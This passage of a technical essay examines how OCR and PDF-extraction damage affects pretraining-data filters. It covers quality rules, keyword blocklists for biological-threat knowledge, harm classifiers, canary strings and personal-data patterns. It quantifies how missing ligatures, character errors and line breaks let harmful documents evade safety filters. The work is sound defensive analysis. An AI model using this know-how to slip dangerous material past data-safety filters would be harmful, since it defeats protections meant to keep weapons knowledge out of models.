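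Filtering also often let through unusable text, including 37 of 60 passages added from scanned books on the Internet Archive. Another filter removed 1,462 scanned works because too little of their text was Tamil. Most were illustrated books, and 506 of the 1,462 contained more than 50,000 Tamil characters each.

For the new corpus, the developers built a garble score, based on a vocabulary from modern web text, and read 20 documents that it flagged and 20 that it did not. They found that:

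- Of the 20 flagged documents, 12 were garbled, so the score's precision in this sample was 60 per cent.
- Three of the ten unflagged OCR documents had the interleaved columns already mentioned, which the score cannot detect.
- The score flagged 29 per cent of the classical texts from Project Madurai, a collection of digitised Tamil literature, although they were readable. Their old vocabulary looked like damage.

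The samples are small. With 12 out of 20, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, and with three out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent (95 per cent confidence intervals). But the errors have clear causes that would probably apply in other languages. A score based on modern vocabulary tends to flag readable text with unusual words and pass familiar words in the wrong order.

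The developers kept the score but used it only for books and OCR text, with a stricter threshold, and exempted the classical collection. None of their rules detects OCR errors that turn one valid word into another, which they found happened often in Tamil. An English equivalent might be "boil" becoming "bail" in a manual.

Some projects look for damage at a finer scale than whole documents. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a model with 400 million parameters that marks individual tokens as likely OCR errors. It is more precise than the project's document-level score, particularly where errors are few, but takes more compute to run on a very large corpus.

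Kocur removed bad lines from the Polish collection instead of whole documents, because no document was mostly noise and deleting documents would have lost a lot of good text. This makes sense for quality but could complicate safety filtering. If the deleted lines contained a document's only blocklisted terms, the rest of the document would pass the filter.

*The German Commons* (2025) uses document rules designed for OCR damage. Its pipeline removes a document if more than 20 per cent of its words are likely fragments of one or two letters, or if more than 10 per cent have odd capitals. It also requires a mean word length between 4.8 and 7.3 characters, a much narrower range than Gopher's. These rules should catch moderate spacing damage that Gopher's miss, but they may miss errors such as "dougb", which is neither a short fragment nor oddly capitalised.

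### Beam's OCR checks

Vision-model OCR provides another signal, the model's confidence in its transcription. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection converted a large collection of PDFs with a vision model that gave each page a confidence score. Reflection then averaged the scores over each document and dropped documents below 0.8.

An average score can hide bad pages. If 90 pages of a manual score 0.95 and 10 score 0.3, the mean is 0.885 and the manual stays in the corpus.

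A confidence score also can't expose every error, because the model may give a high probability to a fluent sentence it invented or to "16 mg" where the page has "15 mg". A high score doesn't prove that the columns are in the right order or that no text is missing. When a pipeline copies a PDF's text layer instead of using OCR, there is normally no confidence score.

Reflection therefore added separate checks for two common failures. One detects pages on which the OCR model got stuck repeating itself, by combining measures such as how much the text compresses, the longest run of identical lines and the share of the page filled by the most common phrase. It also detects long runs of counting, where the text changes slightly each time.

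On Reflection's test set, this detector caught 99.3 per cent of severe cases. It had 92.0 per cent recall and 89.5 per cent precision across all cases of repetition, and wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent of clean pages. These rates imply that roughly one page in 200 had a repetition fault. Reflection included extra high-risk pages in the test to find enough faulty ones, then weighted the results to represent the whole corpus.

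The other check removes blank or badly faded pages, with a precision of 98.2 per cent and a recall of 96.5 per cent. It uses the page image because OCR models sometimes produce text for empty pages. The report gives no comparable error rates for the 0.8 confidence threshold.

Reflection removes individual faulty pages and discards a document only if more than 10 per cent of its pages contain repetition. Gopher's rules use totals for the whole document, so one page of repeated text in a long manual would normally be too small a share to trigger them. Page-level checks find more damage, but the pages they remove may be the ones that would have shown a safety filter what the manual was about.

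### A page of nonsense in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also studied text that looks like normal English but means nothing. The text came from crawler tarpits, programs that some website owners use to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One of these, Nepenthes, picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in a sample of real writing, so short phrases look normal but the sentences make no sense.

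The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, Hugging Face's web corpus, and found one Nepenthes page. The page contains the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had given it an English score of 0.985.

The classifier measures only whether the words are English, and they are, so that score is not really a mistake. Gopher's quality rules also passed nearly all the Nepenthes text, since it has ordinary word lengths and plenty of stop words. This text is probably the closest thing anyone has tested to interleaved columns, although it stops making sense more often.

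One Nepenthes page in 443 million documents is very few, but Common Crawl had captured only 36 in the two crawls that the researchers searched. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0 per cent survived, compared with 33.2 per cent of raw Common Crawl pages that had passed the language filter. The pipeline therefore removes most of this nonsense, mainly through FineWeb's own additional rules.

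Those rules seem to depend more on a page's layout than on its meaning. In another test, the researchers put generated nonsense into a page format copied from a different tarpit, and 91.9 per cent survived FineWeb's pipeline. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, survival fell to 16.4 per cent. PDF extraction often breaks lines mid-sentence, so a readable document could fail a punctuation rule if the extractor doesn't rejoin the lines.

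### How much readable text survives

To judge what these filters do to damaged text, it helps to know how often they keep text that is intact. Graf and colleagues replaced comments on real web pages with short planted passages, all of them readable, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters:

| Stage | Share of the pages reaching it that passed |
|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Language filter | 40.4% |
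| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All three | 5.5% |

With the original comments left in, 7.2 per cent of pages survived filtering. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so they usually keep or remove a short passage along with the text around it.

These figures provide a baseline, but they do not measure the effect of damage. If only 5 per cent of garbled web pages survived a pipeline like this, that would be weak evidence that it detects garbled text, since it also removes more than 90 per cent of readable pages. A fair test, which none of these projects ran, would compare how many clean and damaged copies of the same documents survive.

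Filters remove some kinds of readable text much more often than average. *MathPile* (2023), which describes a mathematics corpus, reports that a language threshold of 0.5 dropped a considerable number of English documents because they were full of mathematical symbols. The project cut the threshold to 0.3 for research papers and 0.1 for Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of genuine software documentation through FineWeb's pipeline, and only 0.3 per cent survived. The rule requiring most words to contain a letter was responsible, probably because code is full of numbers and symbols.

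Reflection found the same problem on a larger scale. Gopher's standard rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each of Reflection's curated collections of web text on mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Reflection therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for each.

Dangerous technical knowledge is likely to be in text with many formulas and figures, so strict quality rules probably remove some harmful manuals by accident. A developer that relaxes the rules to keep good technical writing loses that protection and has to rely more on the safety filter.

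The rules most reliably catch damage that changes the shape of words throughout a document. Text with spaced-out letters, missing spaces or long repetition loops usually fails at least one rule. Text like "7KH HIILFLHQW", where a PDF's missing character table has shifted every letter, also usually fails because no stop words remain.

A document with missing ligatures, in which "filter" has become "lter" throughout, can pass both the quality rules and a blocklist. None of the eight stop words in the quality rules contains "fi", "fl" or "ff", so the document still has normal stop words and word lengths. Swapped letters can have the same effect. Interleaved columns and scrambled tables also tend to pass the quality rules, but their individual words stay intact, so a blocklist can still match them.

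## Keyword lists and the documents they fail to match

A garbled document that passes the language and quality filters still has to pass the safety filter, which often begins with a blocklist. Searching for listed terms takes little enough computation to run on every document in a corpus, but a plain search misses any mention of a term that has even one wrong character. Whether the search misses the whole document depends on how many listed terms the document contains and whether the same error recurs.

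*Deep Ignorance* describes such a filter in unusual detail. Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built it to stop models from learning "proxy" knowledge for biological threats, which is specialist biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

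### A blocklist, then a classifier

The WMDP-Bio benchmark came with 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to read 15,231 of the proxy papers and list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. To exclude general biology vocabulary, at least 40 per cent of a term's occurrences also had to be in proxy papers.

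The resulting list had 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes "paratope" (the part of an antibody that binds to its target), "interferon response" and "firefly luciferase" (a glowing enzyme that laboratories use as a marker).

If a document contains at least two terms on the blocklist, the filter sends it to a classifier. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

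The chunk rule, which removes a document if any chunk is flagged, helps with partly damaged documents because one undamaged chunk can be enough to remove a manual. It also makes long harmless documents more likely to be removed by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless chunks, independently of each other, a harmless document of 30 chunks would have a 45 per cent chance of removal.

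More than 90 per cent of documents never reach the classifier, which keeps the filter's total cost below 1 per cent of the computation used for training. But it also limits recall:

recall of the filter = share of harmful documents escalated × share of those that the classifier flags

If damage hides the listed terms, no improvement to the classifier will recover the document.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on differently filtered versions of the same data. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with an "annealing" stage of 50 billion tokens, which had more scientific papers. In some versions, the blocklist was the only filter and removed every document it would otherwise have escalated.

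| Filter in both stages | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

The scores for the 0.5 threshold come from EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The WMDP-Bio score is the average of two versions of the test, and the general score is the average of four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

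A threshold of 0.0105 is very strict, since it removes a document if the classifier scores any chunk at just over 1 per cent. Raising it to 0.5 more than halved the number of annealing documents removed, but the model learned more of the unwanted biology. Guessing would score 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio. The 0.5 threshold eliminated about 41 per cent of the unfiltered model's margin above that, the 0.0105 threshold 62 per cent and the blocklist alone 67 per cent. The scores for the last two differ by only 0.6 percentage points on tests of about 1,000 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

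### Accuracy on labelled data

The blocklist had 98.02 per cent recall and 58.28 per cent precision on labelled papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten. With labelled web documents added, recall was 98.21 per cent and precision 44.02 per cent. Shilov and colleagues cited these figures, which are for the blocklist without the classifier.

Neither test shows how many harmful web pages the blocklist misses. The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The blocklist had already escalated all the labelled web documents, so it was almost certain to catch them again.

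The published counts fit this explanation. The test set had 9,782 proxy papers and rewrites, plus 1,027 web documents labelled as proxy knowledge. If the blocklist caught all of the web documents and 98.02 per cent of the rest, the combined recall would be 98.21 per cent, the reported figure. A garbled web page that the blocklist missed could not have entered the test.

To make the labelled data more varied, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. This changed the style of the text but did not imitate OCR errors or broken PDFs.

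The labelled web documents give a rough idea of the blocklist's precision on ordinary web text. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 escalated documents and put 8,538 of them, or 11 per cent, in the proxy category. If that sample is typical and the labels are right, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist matches are harmless, and its precision is much lower than the 44 per cent measured on the test set.

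*Deep Ignorance* does not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. It argues that recall must have been fairly high, since the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. Those scores are good evidence about the corpus as a whole but weak evidence about damaged text, because if there were few damaged documents, the filter could miss all of them without much effect on the scores.

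The lead author later worried, for a different reason, that the work had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering (O'Brien, 2026, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). Anyone who can download a model can train it further on the filtered-out material or put that material in a prompt.

### What the filter removed

The team also looked at a small random sample of the documents removed from the annealing data by the blocklist and classifier together. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers or web pages. The sample included a paper on hepatitis B, which is at least in the right field, but also:

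- a news story about oil prices and Covid
- a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of English sentences with French translations, one of them about drought monitoring.

Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, probably should have been kept. It isn't clear which two biology terms the programmer's question contained.

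Wrongly removing documents did little harm to the benchmark scores. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the team wrote that losing about 10 per cent of the training data had made little difference on most tests, and that they had come to think filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much. A developer who agrees could use a looser search that also finds damaged terms.

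### How character errors hide a term

Nobody on the team tested the filter on damaged text, so the effect of damage has to come from a calculation. Suppose that each character has a probability c of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that the search needs an exact match. A term of L characters then survives with probability:

(1 − c)^L

"Firefly luciferase" has 18 characters, including the space. Its chance of surviving intact is 0.70 if 2 per cent of characters are wrong, 0.40 at 5 per cent and 0.15 at 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, the eight-character "paratope" survives 66 per cent of the time, but the 56-character "human papilloma virus–associated squamous cell carcinoma", also in the published sample, survives only 6 per cent of the time. Blocklists of rare technical terms cause fewer wrongful removals than lists of common words, but the terms tend to be long, so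 errors are more likely to prevent a match.

The filter needs two matches, so a document can lose some terms and still reach the classifier. Let s be the chance that one term survives. If a document contains five different 18-character terms, each appearing once, the chance that fewer than two survive is:

(1 − s)^5 + 5s(1 − s)^4

| Characters wrong | One term survives | None of the five survives | Fewer than two survive | Fewer than three survive |
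|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 0.3% | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 40% | 8% | 34% | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 44% | 84% | 97% |

The last column matters because the rule is slightly uncertain. *Deep Ignorance* usually gives it as "two or more" terms, but in one sentence as "more than two". At a 5 per cent error rate, that difference would raise the share of documents missed from 34 to 69 per cent. The column for no surviving terms applies to blocklists that act on a single match, such as the word list used for the web corpus C4.

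Real error rates may often be lower than those in the table. In the legible passages that Kocur corrected by hand, 0.68 per cent of characters were wrong. At that rate, fewer than one document in 1,000 with five such terms would go unmatched. But nearly half of Kocur's passages were too damaged to correct, and the calculation does not cover text that damaged.

The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, because a faded scan has far more errors than a sharp one. Suppose one document in five has 10 per cent of its characters wrong and the other four are perfect. The average error rate is 2 per cent, for which the table gives a 3 per cent chance of a miss. But the blocklist would actually miss about 17 per cent of the documents, including nearly all the damaged ones. An average error rate for a whole corpus can therefore make a blocklist look much safer than it is.

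Errors can also cluster within a document, for instance in a smudged corner of each page. This usually makes the blocklist more likely to catch the document, because several errors in one term prevent only the same match that a single error would, and terms elsewhere on the page stay intact.

### Repeated mentions

Repeated mentions protect a document against random errors. If a term appears n times, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

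1 − (1 − s)^n

If 10 per cent of characters are wrong, there is a 15 per cent chance that a single copy of "firefly luciferase" is intact. If the term appears ten times, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one copy is intact. If a document contains five such terms once each, there is an 84 per cent chance that fewer than two of them match. That chance falls to 0.6 per cent if each of the five appears ten times, and to 18 per cent if the document instead contains 20 different terms once each.

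Random errors are therefore mainly a problem for short texts, such as abstracts, forum posts and the surviving part of a truncated PDF. A keyword list would miss a book-length manual only if the text were very heavily damaged.

Repetition gives no protection against systematic errors such as missing ligatures, which turn every "firefly luciferase" into "re y luciferase".

The 100-term sample in *Deep Ignorance* gives an idea of how many terms each fault would affect:

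| Fault | Terms affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Missing "fi", "fl" or "ffi" ligatures | 5 |
| Missing Greek letters | 5 |
| Every "h" read as "b" | 26 |
| Every letter shifted, as in "7KH HIILFLHQW" | 100 |

Missing ligatures would break only about one term in twenty, so a paper with a varied vocabulary would probably still have two intact terms. Even if OCR misread every "h", the filter would miss only about 2 per cent of documents containing five terms picked at random from the list.

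The terms in a real document are not a random selection from the blocklist. A short text about imaging might contain only two listed terms, "firefly luciferase" and "immunodeficient mice". Both contain "fi", so losing that ligature would hide the document from the filter. Smaller blocklists are more vulnerable because a document is less likely to contain other listed terms that the fault leaves intact.

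Line breaks cause a milder systematic fault. In the published sample, 67 of the 100 terms contain a space, so a line break can split them. In a column with eight words to a line, about one in eight mentions of a two-word term will run over the end of a line. A search for the term with an ordinary space will miss these mentions unless normalisation has turned line breaks into spaces.

### Looser matching

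A developer could allow one wrong character in each term. The chance of a match then becomes:

(1 − c)^L + Lc(1 − c)^(L − 1)

For the document with five 18-character terms, this would cut the chance of a miss from 34 to 1 per cent at a 5 per cent error rate, and from 84 to 26 per cent at a 10 per cent error rate. These figures cover only substituted characters. Handling lost or added characters requires a more flexible search, which takes more computation.

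Looser matching can produce false matches on short terms. The sample includes "eif2b", the name of a protein complex, and a search that allowed one wrong character would also match "eif2a", a different protein. A developer could avoid many such false matches by allowing errors only in long terms, where the allowance is also most useful. Systematic faults often change more than one character, so allowing one wrong character would not recover "re y luciferase", which has lost four letters.

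Escalating documents to the classifier after one keyword match would also catch more damaged text. The classifier would then have to process more documents, and this change would not improve its accuracy on damaged text.

### Errors in the list itself

The blocklist's terms came from the text of scientific papers, so the list could also contain extraction errors. Two entries in the published sample look like possible examples.

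The "opaltm" in the entry "opaltm 7-color manual ihc kit" was probably "Opal™" originally. A common form of normalisation replaces the trademark sign with the letters "TM", so the change may have been deliberate rather than an extraction error. If the filter normalises documents the same way, the entry will match papers that print the sign. Otherwise, it will miss both those papers and papers that leave the sign out.

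The entry "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis" is missing an "i" from the usual spelling, "lymphohistiocytosis". The error could come from an author's typo, OCR or the language model used to extract the terms. A paper with the correct spelling would not match this entry, although the full list may also contain the correct form.

Other odd-looking entries are probably genuine. "Winpac-cocv.g" includes the name of WinPac, a cell line that *Large-Scale Production of Lentiviral Vectors* describes. "Kc207813" has the format of a reference number in a genetic database. The Greek letters and ligatures in the sample are all intact, which suggests that the source papers' text was mostly clean.

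The removed documents printed in *Deep Ignorance* are missing dashes and accented letters throughout. A basketball article has "201920" where the season should be "2019–20", and a French passage has "mtorologique" for "météorologique". The characters may have disappeared when the team typeset the paper, in which case the filter ran on undamaged text.

If these characters were already missing from the training corpus, Greek letters were probably missing too. The listed term "ifn-α/β" would then appear in documents as "ifn-/" and never match. The filter still removed these documents, so losing such characters would not always have hidden a text from it. This is the closest the published material comes to a real example of the filter processing damaged text, and it is ambiguous.

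### Personal-data patterns

Filters for personal data often search for a pattern instead of a fixed term. A simple pattern for an email address is a run of letters, digits or dots, then "@", then a similar run that includes a dot. Wrong letters usually don't prevent a match, so this pattern finds both "jane.smith@example.com" and "jane.srnith@example.com".

A pattern that matches email addresses can fail if the "@" or the last dot is garbled, or if stray spaces appear. If only the two punctuation marks have to survive, the chance of a match is (1 − c)^2, where c is the character error rate. At a 5 per cent error rate, that is 90 per cent, whereas an exact search for the whole 22-character address would succeed only 32 per cent of the time.

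Patterns that match numbers are more fragile because OCR often confuses digits with letters. It might turn the internet address "192.0.2.17" into "l92.O.2.l7", and a pattern that accepts only digits and dots would miss that.

Repetition helps a blocklist, which can remove a whole document after finding one or two intact terms, but it makes deleting an address harder because the pattern has to match every copy. Assuming each copy has a 90 per cent chance of matching, the chance of deleting all ten copies of an address is about 35 per cent. Hugging Face's PDF corpus, from which the company removes email and IP addresses, could have this problem, but how many addresses it actually misses is unknown.

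### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that authors put in a document to ask developers not to train on it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced them in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They wanted to keep the test questions out of training data so that models could not memorise the answers. The marker has no effect unless a developer searches for it and removes the documents that contain it.

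A typical canary has 36 characters: 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. Under the same assumptions as before, an exact search finds it 48 per cent of the time at a 2 per cent error rate, 16 per cent at 5 per cent and 2 per cent at 10 per cent. If a file contains the canary only once, a single error in it makes the search miss the file. Spelling checkers can't repair a canary, because it isn't made of words.

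The hyphens add a systematic risk because, if the marker wraps onto a second line in a PDF, the extractor may treat a hyphen as a word break and delete it. The search then fails even though every digit is correct. A quality filter that removes odd-looking lines could also delete the marker and keep the questions.

These failures are inferred from how the damage works, not taken from recorded cases. A developer can easily guard against some of them by ignoring hyphens and spaces, or by searching for only part of the marker. A run of 12 digits will very rarely match by accident, and it stays intact 54 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of characters are wrong.

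Searching for the test questions is more reliable, because a question contains many overlapping runs of words and only one of them has to match. If 4.71 per cent of words are wrong, as in Kocur's legible passages, a given run of eight words survives about 68 per cent of the time, so a question of several sentences will almost always contain at least one intact run. This method also finds copies that never had a marker, but the developer must already have the questions.

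## Harm classifiers trained on clean text

A harm classifier combines evidence from the whole text, so a single misspelt word rarely decides the result, as it can with a blocklist that needs an exact match. But developers mostly train and test these classifiers on clean text. Their performance on damaged text largely has to be inferred, with some help from a few tests of classifiers built for other purposes.

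### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

A classifier based on a language model first splits the text into tokens. One common method finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with what is left. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of pieces. Suppose a tiny one contains only "flour", "our", "fl", "on" and the single letters:

| Damage | Extracted text | Tokens |
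|---|---|---|
| None | flour | flour |
| "u" read as "n" | flonr | fl, on, r |
| Letters spaced apart | f l o u r | f, l, o, u, r |
| Missing "fl" ligature | our | our |

The classifier replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token was used in the training text. The vector for "flour" would probably be similar to those for "bread" and "dough". The fragments "fl", "on" and "r" occur in many unrelated words, so their vectors contain little information about baking. When the ligature is missing, the classifier uses the vector for an ordinary but unrelated English word.

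The surrounding words can make up for some of this damage. An encoder, which adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens on both sides, could still classify "mix the flonr with yeast and warm water" as a recipe. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, argue that encoders tolerate mild damage for this reason.

*See the Text* (2025) puts more weight on the damage errors do. The researchers added errors to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and gave the questions to one model as tokens and to another as images of text. Accuracy fell much further with tokens, and the gap grew as the errors increased. The researchers attribute this to the way even a small typo can change the whole token sequence. Both accounts may be right, since context helps only while most of the neighbouring words are intact.

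### Cheap and expensive classifiers

FastText is among the trained classifiers that need the least computation. It can break words into fragments, such as every run of three characters. With a marker added at each end, "laboratory" has ten such runs, and a wrong letter in the middle changes three of them. "Flour" has five, and misspelling it as "flonr" also changes three, leaving two. Long technical terms, which a blocklist is most likely to miss when text is garbled, therefore hold up best in this kind of classifier.

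FastText can also use whole words and pairs of neighbouring words, which errors disrupt more easily. If 4.71 per cent of words are wrong, as in the legible passages that Kocur corrected, and the errors are independent, about 91 per cent of pairs contain no errors.

Small encoders need more compute but use context. Their training text can matter more than their size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built classifiers to find medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.81 at labelling individual tokens in web pages. A model with 224 million parameters, trained partly on medical papers, reached 0.89. The researchers did not test damaged text, but the result suggests that a small encoder might handle OCR errors better if its training text contained some.

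Prompted large models can probably read more garbled text than other classifiers can, including many misspelt or run-together words, but they are too slow to label a whole corpus. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) timed the labelling of 100,000 text samples on an H100 chip. Llama 3.1 took 3.4 hours, and their small encoder, Celadon, took five minutes. At those speeds, a billion samples would need about 34,000 chip-hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon.

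Developers often have a large model label some examples, then train a small classifier to imitate the labels. This doesn't by itself give the small classifier the large model's ability to read garbled text, particularly if all the examples are clean. Even a large classifier can't recover a paragraph that text extraction left out.

### Anthropic's weapons-data filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The methods, developed at Anthropic, fall into five kinds:

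- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what is harmful
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on, or prompted with, harmful documents, which flags a text if the second model finds it much more predictable
- fastText, using pairs of words
- a search for listed names, scored by how densely they occur.

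The team had no labelled documents, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For the harmless documents, Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Sonnet built to comply with all requests answered questions from WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 on these documents, 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model came second with 0.94. The comparison may have favoured Sonnet because it had also written the documents.

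Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team ran the small model instead and tried adding a name search or Sonnet as a second step. The team then trained new language models on the filtered data. The name search brought no consistent improvement. Adding Sonnet was worse, because the trained model's weapons score rose slightly when it should have fallen.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones (distribution shift). They add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt and easier to convey through labelled examples. The design may also have contributed. If Sonnet rechecked only documents that the small model had flagged, as the description "2-step" suggests, it could only return documents to the corpus, not catch ones the small model had missed. If each step caught 90 per cent of harmful documents and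 their errors were independent, the two together would catch 81 per cent.

The team chose the small model alone. Filtering with it at a removal threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Scores on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision, but it cannot show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

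None of these tests included text damaged during extraction. The synthetic documents were fluent answers, presumably without broken words or merged columns. If an F1 of 0.96 did not hold on real web pages, a developer has little reason to expect such a score to hold on garbled PDFs.

### Tests on OCR errors

Hassan and colleagues did measure the effect of character errors, though on topics and not on harm. They trained a classifier to sort titles and abstracts from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. It was a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The researchers trained it on clean text, then put artificial errors into the test text. The chance of an error in a word t with |t| characters was:

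P(error | t) = 0.15 × |t|^(−0.5)

Half of the errors replaced a character, a quarter deleted one and a quarter inserted one. The researchers also built a spelling corrector. It replaces an unknown word only if a known word within two edits fits the context much better, and it leaves codes such as "IL-6" alone.

They ran the classifier on 10,000 examples under four conditions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three topics:

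| Condition | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 0.7732 |
| Noisy | With artificial errors | 0.7654 |
| Restored | With errors, then corrected | 0.7717 |
| Safety | Original, passed through the corrector | 0.7721 |

The corrector recovered about 80 per cent of a loss that was less than 0.01. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

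The error formula probably makes the damage look milder than it would be in practice. It gives long words fewer errors than short ones, whereas random character errors hit long words more often. The last column of this table assumes that 0.68 per cent of characters are wrong, the rate in Kocur's legible passages:

| Word length | Chance of an error under the formula | Chance with random character errors |
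|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 9 characters | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 16 characters | 3.8% | 10.3% |

The formula therefore protects long technical terms, which are often the best evidence of a text's topic. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors don't cover complex layouts or broken tables.

They also tried BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical text, on 103 real abstracts that software had extracted. Correcting the text made no clear difference to the results, which they take as a sign that encoders are robust to mild damage. But they didn't test clean versions of the same abstracts, so the comparison shows only that this corrector didn't help.

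A test with real OCR gave a more worrying result. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) describes an encoder, BERT, that its researchers trained on clean text and tested on the output of two OCR programs, Hanvon and TAL. On one dataset the scores were:

| Test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Hanvon OCR | 0.756 | 0.646 | 0.697 |
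| TAL OCR | 0.725 | 0.604 | 0.659 |

The share of missed texts rose from 25 to about 40 per cent with TAL, while precision stayed the same or improved. If a harm classifier failed in this way, a developer who checked only the removed documents would see nothing wrong. Training on text with simulated errors raised recall on the TAL output to 0.708 without lowering precision.

Studies of scientific text also found that errors in the training data can help. Jiang (2022) reports this for word vectors, and *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports it for encoders that identify how two concepts in a sentence are related. In both studies, OCR errors in the test text could lower performance.

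Garbled text may be easier to classify in whole documents than in single sentences. *Is your OCR good enough?* (2021) tested document classification on Dutch collections and concluded that OCR quality is "probably" good enough. A long document has many clues to its subject, which helps a filter that looks for whole manuals, but a filter that looks for one dangerous paragraph in a long report has fewer clues to use.

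For toxicity, most published examples are false alarms. Arnett and colleagues ran an existing classifier, built for modern web text, on historical documents. It gave a toxicity score of 0.97 to a harmless French passage about church bells, which was mostly in capitals and had wrongly decoded accents. A passage from the Bible scored 0.99. The French passage's language and capitals may also have affected its score, so the example doesn't show how much the decoding errors contributed.

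Arnett and colleagues also cite *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) as evidence that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate. That paper used word vectors to study bias in colonial Caribbean newspapers, so it is indirect evidence at best.

Their own classifier, Celadon, comes closer to a harm classifier made for damaged text. They trained it on about 640,000 samples of historical text, much of it produced by OCR. A program had corrected some of the OCR errors, and Llama 3.1 had labelled each sample for violence and four kinds of discrimination. Celadon's accuracy, adjusted for the rarity of toxic text, was between 70 and 75 per cent in every category. But Llama also labelled the test data, and the researchers didn't compare clean and damaged copies of the same text.

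### Taking the higher of two scores

A developer can also run two classifiers and act on the more alarming result. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 with a prompted language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and a fine-tuned encoder, gte-base, and kept the higher score. They tested this on pages that another model, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled:

| Classifier | Recall, counting scores of 1 or more as harmful | Recall, counting scores of 3 or more |
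|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.775 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.894 | 0.523 |
| Higher of the two | 0.954 | 0.748 |

The combination clearly caught more harmful pages, but not as many as it would have if the two classifiers had made their errors independently. At the lower cut-off, gte-base missed 22.5 per cent of the harmful pages and Qwen missed 10.6 per cent, so with independent errors both would have missed 2.4 per cent. The combination missed 4.6 per cent. At the higher cut-off it missed 25 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent expected from independent errors. Some pages were evidently hard for both classifiers, even though the test was not designed to include damaged text.

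Damage would probably make the errors overlap more, because both classifiers get the same extracted text. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

If OCR has misspelt the important words, Qwen may recognise some that gte-base doesn't, so combining the two can help. If extraction has dropped the important page, the last term is close to 1 and the second classifier adds almost nothing. A developer would gain more by giving the second classifier a different version of the document, such as a fresh OCR transcript.

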